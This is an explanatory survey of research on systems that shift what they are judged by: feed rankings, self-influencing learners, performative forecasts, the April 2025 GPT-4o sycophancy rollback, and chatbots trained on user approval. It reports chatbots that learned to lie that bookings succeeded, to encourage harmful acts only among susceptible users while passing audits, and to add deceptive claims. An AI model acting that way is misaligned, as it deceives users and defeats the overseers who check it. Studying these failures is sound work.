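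The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. Posts chosen by the ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). Participants wanted these posts slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but wanted the political ones less (−0.18 SD), even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking.

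Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten posts each person rated most highly. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility largely solved this problem. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of posts might get different results.

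A ranking based on stated preferences can score poorly when a company judges it by engagement. Suppose that 70 of the 100 people who saw the holiday photos say they want more posts like that, but only 30 say the same about the political insult. Replacing the insult with the photos would satisfy 40 more people. It would also reduce the score from 125 points to 40, a loss of 68%, mostly because the score would no longer include points from people arguing with a post they did not want to see. The rule that Stepanov described would probably prevent the change.

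The long-run loss may be smaller than such a test suggests, because people who get the feed they want may be more likely to stay. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. They also report that Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile posts lower in people's Twitter feeds and found no fall in liking or sharing. Surveys would still be difficult for a company to use in practice, because far fewer people answer them than click on posts, and some respondents may give the answer that sounds respectable.

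In autumn 2024, X's feed showed a similar gap between what users valued and what the algorithm promoted. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. The values that the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second sample the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

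Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain this. People reply to posts that offend their values, and the algorithm, which weights a likely reply up to 27 times as heavily as a likely "like", then shows them more posts of that kind. In their data, likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies matched them less well and, for Democrats, ran slightly against them. But the data covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up under 7% of engagement. The study also looked at each feed only once, so it cannot show that the mismatch grows. Epstein and colleagues say a causal test has yet to be done.

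### Experiments on political views

During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They looked for effects between two weeks and three months later. Milli and colleagues report that Guess's team found no significant change in how people felt about the opposing party.

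In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that recommendations had little effect on opinions. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that imitated YouTube, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some participants were shown three videos that took the same side as the last one and one that didn't, while others were shown an even split.

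The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Opinions barely moved, and the largest detectable shift was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method could detect persuasion, because the first video, which the researchers assigned, did affect people with moderate views. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos also had little effect. But sessions in the first three experiments averaged about 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of vulnerable people.

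In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason why the 2020 experiment found no effect. That experiment switched the ranking off for people who had already been using it, and any lasting influence might have remained. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

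| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off are. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

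The accounts that people followed probably explain part of the difference. The ranked feed promoted conservative activists, and some users began to follow them, so those activists would also appear in the users' chronological feeds. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in that feed by conservative accounts ended up 9 percentage points higher for those the researchers moved to the ranked feed than for those who stayed. A company that tested its ranking only by switching it off could therefore wrongly conclude that the ranking had never influenced anyone.

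The evidence on the effect of switching the ranking on comes from only 1,206 people, who had all been using the chronological feed. They may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence, although adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not change the result. The effect may also be specific to X in 2023. But ranking can affect feelings about political opponents as well as views on issues. Gauthier and colleagues describe a study in which Piccardi and colleagues influenced how users felt about the other party by moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in their feeds.

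None of these experiments tested Russell's claim directly. They show that a feed can change opinions, but a person whose views have moved to the right is not necessarily easier to predict. Stronger party loyalty might make political clicks more predictable, but party loyalty did not change in the X experiment. A direct test would give people different feeds for several months and then show everyone the same varied selection of posts. Researchers could compare how accurately they predicted each group's clicks from equal amounts of data. Predictions on the ordinary feeds would not be a fair test, because anyone's clicks look predictable if the feed covers only one subject.

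### Changes that reach everyone

An experiment that gives different users different feeds cannot measure how ranking changes the supply of posts, because all the users draw on the same supply. Suppose half of all political posts are negative before a ranking change, and parties respond by making 80% of their posts negative. Researchers later give some users a chronological feed, in which 80% of political posts are negative, and compare it with the ranked feed, in which 85% are. They would conclude that ranking adds 5 percentage points, although its full effect is the 35-point rise from 50% to 85%. If the parties had never changed their behaviour, the figures might have been 50% and 55%, and the researchers would have found the same 5 points, which in that case would be the full effect.

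A small effect in such an experiment does not show that ranking is harmless, nor does it suggest a large hidden effect. The experiment can also miss changes in shared norms. If people learn from ranked feeds that insults are normal, users of a chronological feed will receive insults too, just as both groups of drivers in a routing experiment share the same traffic. Milli and colleagues note that long-run effects on content could be larger than those they measured if users learn to post what the ranking promotes. They also note that other studies have found no lasting change in users' beliefs.

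Trends across a whole society do not settle the question either. Responding to Hagey and Horwitz's report, a Facebook spokesman said that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed. Researchers therefore cannot attribute all later hostility to the 2018 change, though it may still have done harm.

A better test would change the ranking for a whole country or language community and compare what creators there post with what creators post in similar places. Google could alternate its routing system daily because drivers respond to directions at once, but this test would have to last for months because publishers need time to hire and train different staff. By 2020, according to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook was already changing the boost for reshared posts in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. These changes could have provided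 a comparison, but Facebook did not choose the countries at random, and violent conflict in Ethiopia and Myanmar would make it hard to tell what had changed people's posts.

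## When a learning system gains by changing what it is tested on

Russell's claim about feeds assumes that training rewards an algorithm for making people more predictable, but ordinary training often does not. A recommender fitted to last week's clicks is not rewarded for how it changes next week's. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show that changing the training procedure can add this reward even if the metric stays the same. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would.

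### An outer loop that rewards steering

In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each normally with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best forecast for each number in a single round is 0, which gives an average total squared error of 2. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the current error but removes 1 from the error in the next round, so doing this every round lowers the average to about 1.25.

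Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round. But an agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the agents to count only the current round's reward, so an agent passes the test by defecting.

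Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners at once and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate makes its own later rounds easier, scores well and gets copied, even though each learner optimises only for the current round. With large populations, the learners often failed. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner by chance, and more frequent copying gives the outer loop more opportunities to spread it.

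Some agents failed without an outer loop. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a running estimate of what each move earns. The agent mostly repeats the move with the highest estimate, so it usually cooperates just after cooperating, when it earns 0, and defects just after defecting, when it earns −0.5. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting, although defecting would have earned more in any given round. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

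These learners were tiny, and the prisoner's dilemma agents had only one adjustable number, so the tests show that an outer loop can reveal the incentive, but not how often this happens in commercial systems. As with the imaginary video service, a company's A/B tests can act as a similar loop if they last long enough for each version to change its own users.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When one learner makes the next round easier, a different learner benefits. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

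The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, in which showing readers a topic makes them more interested in it and readers who like what they see visit more often. With an outer loop, 20 recommenders became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of reader was left. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive.

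The simulation assumes that exposure changes tastes, so it is weak evidence of how much real readers would change. In the experiments with imitation YouTube recommendations, for example, opinions barely changed. The comparison between training methods is more informative, because both faced the same simulated readers. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) and found that context swapping slowed the change in tastes at first but eventually increased it. Swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and in this simulation accurate recommendations change tastes faster.

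### Learners that influence their own objective

Some systems also learn their goals while acting, usually from people's feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls it *feedback tampering* when such a system influences the feedback that trains its reward function.

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer. A child who aims to be a banker gets 10 points for succeeding, while a child who aims to be a doctor gets 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the objective worth more points by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions change which objective it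 should expect to end up with.

If the parents are certain to agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which one, the learning process is *uninfluenceable*, because asking either parent only reveals a fact about the world. The researchers want learning to work this way because the learner then cannot push the answer towards an easier objective.

A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win earns the point, so the process is unriggable. But the program should press the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

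One experiment used simple agents trained on a small grid with two parents, a pile of money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1 from the score. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then collected the money. It scored 9.5, although walking straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking, so it remained formally undecided between the careers, and took the money, which it valued at 4.9. Under the doctor objective, which either parent would have given it, this scored −0.1.

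To stop a system from gaining by changing what it is tested on, designers can define its objective by what people would have said if the system had not interfered. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to pursue whatever goal someone would have written down and put in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the person would have written. This protection makes mistakes harder to fix, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance.

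### When the person being served changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the opinions of the person they serve. In its main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a believer. Bob originally values each showing at −100, but once he is a believer he values it at 100.

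Suppose the system acts for three days and doing nothing is always worth 0. Showing Bob the material every day scores −300 by his original judgement and +300 by his later one. If we score each day by his judgement that day, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over several days adds up rewards in roughly this way, so its best policy is to change Bob's judgement by showing him the material.

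The figures do not prove that converting Bob is wrong. They would be the same if a parent gave piano lessons to a child who hated them at first and later loved them. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story can reverse our judgement while the mathematics stays the same. They compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise:

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
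|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays if the system acts for long enough |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converting Bob pays even if the system acts only once |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system cannot aim to improve on that development, and may still cause unwanted change |
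| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how the person develops | Often only doing nothing, or something very close to it, is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person's in the present moment only | Clickbait pays, because its later costs do not count |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the version, and the system may still move the person away from it |
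| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become; all must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often only doing nothing passes, as in Bob's case |

A system evaluated by a person's initial judgement can still have an incentive to influence them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

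The cautious notions fail because they also rule out worthwhile influence, such as teaching or therapy. The last notion gives a veto to any version of a person that the system could create, including one that only manipulation would produce. The examples are simple and prove only that each notion can fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose judgement should count.

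Philosophers have asked how preferences form as well as what they are. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*, a process that adjusts people's wants to what is available without their noticing or controlling it. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less and from learning by experience. The fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them, but someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the city will not change their mind merely because a cottage becomes available.

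Elster used the idea to argue against utilitarianism. If people stop wanting what they cannot have, satisfying their remaining wants is a poor test of whether a society treats them justly. The imaginary bus company's cleaners may have stopped asking for a late bus because there wasn't one. If so, running it again for a few months could revive the demand.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and comes to reason from that version instead. Someone might begin exercising for their health and end up chasing a daily step count. This can happen without any option disappearing. Nguyen objects even to fairly accurate measures. Institutions design measures to work for many people at once, so a person who adopts one gives up the work of fitting their values to their own life.

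If residents came to judge mobility by flow scores, as conjectured, that would be value capture. Elster and Nguyen would both ask how the residents' standards had changed. The scores in the Bob example record only his judgements before and after, so they cannot show whether those judgements changed through learning, adaptation or capture.

### Forecasters who can change the outcome

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting machine whose answers shape events. It questions whether a system is safer because it only makes predictions and never acts on the world directly. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* picks out two concerns from the story, that people will make the machine's forecasts come true and that the machine will nudge the world towards being easier to predict. John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic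 ($100 prize)* (2019) considers a machine that does not recognise itself in its own model of the world. That model could still include a Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts seem accurate.

Forecasters usually earn points under a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports their true beliefs. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this guarantee fails when forecasts influence events. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast, *p*, of the chance of a run on a bank. Readers react, and the actual chance becomes

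*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Three forecasts are honest, in the sense that they remain correct after publication. None of them gets the best score under squared error, where lower is better:

| Forecast of a bank run | Actual chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system that maximised its score would announce that a bank run was certain, which would make one very likely. With the honest forecast of 10%, the bank would probably have survived. Restricting the system to honest forecasts would still not lead it to choose 10% over 90%, because the two score equally well.

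The bank is not a rare exception. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 100%. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, the average gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7.

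For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But the rule must then punish the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake when forecasting near two-thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast's error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts, with a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

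Forecasters can also state what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing whenever it expects many Covid-19 cases. If distancing always works and cases always surge without it, any single forecast of the number of cases will be wrong. The pair of forecasts "few cases with distancing, many without" is correct whatever the government does.

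Ordinary scoring rules can reward lies about such pairs too. Suppose distancing has a 50% chance of preventing a surge, while doing nothing guarantees one. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the government orders distancing and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that distancing is certain to fail, the government does nothing, the surge arrives as forecast and the error is 0. Nobody can test the false claim, because nobody tries distancing. This fits the strong version of the self-confirmation claim, since the lie improves the forecaster's score and removes the apparent reason for distancing.

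Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for how well the decision turns out. This removes the reason to lie about distancing, but somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome. They also propose scoring forecasters with an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it.

By 2026, AI systems rivalled professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus, so these problems now matter in practice. But a system can forecast well without steering events. Training on questions whose answers are already known cannot reward a system for influencing those answers, and one forecast among many may change nobody's behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues show that forecasts are close to honest in a model of a prediction market where each trader has little weight. The risk of steering is greater if many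 people act on one system's forecasts and its developer then trains it on those forecasts' scores.

### Removing the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues propose a *path-specific* objective, which lets a system respond to a fact about the world without gaining by changing it. Designers mark part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as *delicate*, meaning that it is easy to manipulate and that a good outcome for it is hard to specify. They then calculate the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. The objective is path-specific because it excludes any reward that the system would gain by changing the delicate part.

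In one example of a path-specific objective, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person. A learner with the path-specific objective values the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, this learner takes the short route.

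In the news simulation, the outer loop applied this by scoring recommenders as if readers' tastes had not changed, or had changed only as they would under a default. Tastes then drifted less than with ordinary scoring, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Tastes still drifted somewhat because people in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see, and even random recommendations had some effect.

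The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence does little harm. It also requires designers to model how people would have changed under the default. Beyond a single step, a simulation can establish this, but experiments alone cannot. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues did not count readers' loyalty, because they reasoned that a service may fairly earn it, and the mix of readers went on changing as before.

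A simpler option is to treat each outcome as fixed when updating a forecast, as routine retraining does. The newspaper's system would then move its forecast to the latest observed rate of bank runs. It would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. Either forecast would match the observed rate, but the bank's survival would depend largely on the system's initial forecast.

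Designers can also shorten the period over which a system collects reward. The system gains from converting Bob only if it acts for at least three days. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of models, influencing someone is always the best policy over a long enough period if average reward is permanently higher afterwards. But a short period can leave out harm that a longer one would count. Clickbait gets clicks at first but later erodes users' trust in the service, and YouTube explored longer periods partly to avoid it.

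Fixed outcomes and short periods will not help much if the developer keeps whichever version scores best over several months. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma optimised only for the current round, but the outer loop still led them to cooperate.

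## Chatbots and AI graders judged by approval

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has used these ratings both to train new versions and to decide which ones to release. An answer can earn a thumbs-up by helping the user or merely by pleasing them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people too much *sycophancy*. If an answer changes how the user sees the problem, the rating will reflect the changed view.

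### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, such as improvements to ChatGPT's memory of users, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

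Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the candid answer until user ratings make up more than a third of the total weight, after which it favours the flattering one.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions. The results were generally good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, and those clicks had also helped shape the update. A model trained to earn approval should do well in such a trial even if its advice has not improved.

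Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against good test results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

Users soon complained that the model had become fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

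This episode may have been an ordinary Goodhart effect, in which users rated praise highly without any change in their standards. For a few days it resembled the strong version of the self-confirmation claim, because the update had produced evidence in its own favour that made the testers' objections look weak. Wider use quickly exposed the effect.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help if users tire of flattery, but not if flattery changes what they think good advice is, just as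 Bob came to value the conspiracy theories in the example by Carroll and colleagues.

### Advice that changes the person who rates it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found evidence of this kind of change. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of the results for three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47), and a relative increase can't be calculated for the set where the human rate was zero.

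That zero resulted from how the researchers chose the prompts. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, keeping only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Individual people would presumably also side with some of these posters, though Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used paid online raters for comparison. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the rates may not describe current chatbots.

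They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the person's actions. In the other two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. The table gives the average effect of an endorsing reply, compared with a disapproving one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

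| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied writing style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as from a person or an AI system | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed live | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. But participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for similar advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

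In these experiments, the chatbot does change the user who judges it. After a flattering conversation, users are more certain that they were right, so the chatbot's agreement looks accurate to them. Participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If a company asked them whether the advice had been good, they would say yes. The other person in the quarrel, who might disagree, does not rate the conversation.

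The experiments cannot show how much of the difference comes from flattery. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Some of those people may have been right in the first place, since the researchers had asked for fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of the same paper) and the disapproving chatbot took the other side regardless. The study also measured what people intended just after one conversation, not what they later did.

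### Training on simulated approval

Experiments that train models on approval from scratch mostly use simulated users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used language models to play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to a small Llama chatbot. The researchers trained the chatbot on the rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

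In one task, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage them, although it had started with ordinary safety training.

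Few real users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The chatbot could see a short description of each user, which presented the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage those users and gave sound advice to everyone else. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

Harm that affects so few people is hard to find. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with the susceptible users. This model also scored the same on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

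The remedies tested worked only in part. Adding conversations from safety datasets, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved scores on the published tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped inventing bookings and started talking users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

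In most of these tasks, the chatbot exploited ratings that followed fixed rules. It came closest to changing the judge in a task where users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Users who went ahead were designed to enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. Their results show what training can produce if some users give such ratings, but not how many real users do. They found similar behaviour in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small by current standards.

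El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. A model wrote two messages on the same subject, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. GPT-4o then checked a separate set of messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for a version of the training that also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

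| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

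The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, but false claims still became more common in five of the six cases. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look worse than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, which is a gain in the share of contests won, with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is a relative increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. The two figures also come from different training methods.

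Deception cannot explain most of Llama's success in sales. Only 2.6% of its pitches misrepresented the product, so even if all of those had turned a loss into a win, more than half of the six-point gain would have come from something else. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, the participants chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but not that false claims were the reason. The strongest evidence for the trade-off is Qwen's social media posts, where false claims nearly tripled, though they became less common in Llama's posts.

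### When the grader is also an AI system

Language models now judge writing too. Employers use them to screen job applications, and shoppers can ask one to choose a product. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models favour text that other models wrote. The study used 109 products and 100 academic papers, each with one description by a person and others by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It asked a range of models to choose products for a client or papers for a literature review.

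Most models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 79–96% of the time, while research assistants who did not know who had written each description chose GPT-4's only 28% of the time. The assistants also chose GPT-4's paper abstracts 60% of the time, so the models may have preferred those abstracts because they were better written. Laurito and colleagues therefore conclude that the models discriminated against human writing about products, but draw no firm conclusion about papers. They describe their human comparison as small and preliminary.

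The measured preference for AI text may be too low, because some models often pick whichever text comes first. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders to balance this out. But if a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and otherwise picks the AI text 90% of the time, it will choose the AI text in only 58% of trials.

A model might favour AI text in general or its own in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used data from the study's 2025 journal version to separate these possibilities. In that version, five models each wrote descriptions and judged those of all five, and the researchers had added 250 film summaries. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across products, papers and films, the advantage for a model's own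 text was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be chance. The data would probably have revealed an advantage of 3.4 points or more.

By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than human judges did. If different models favour the same kind of text, an employer cannot remove the bias just by screening with a different model from the one applicants use. Familiarity may explain this overlap. Żatuchin cites a study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

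### How applicants adapt

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested how language models screen job applications. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such models became common, and had several models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for length, vocabulary, tone and other features of the writing, the researchers report a bias of 67–82% for the major models, defined as the difference between the two selection rates. A bias of 82% means the model picked its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

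When the alternative came from another model, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to Llama's, but GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own. These mixed results fit Żatuchin's finding of largely shared preferences.

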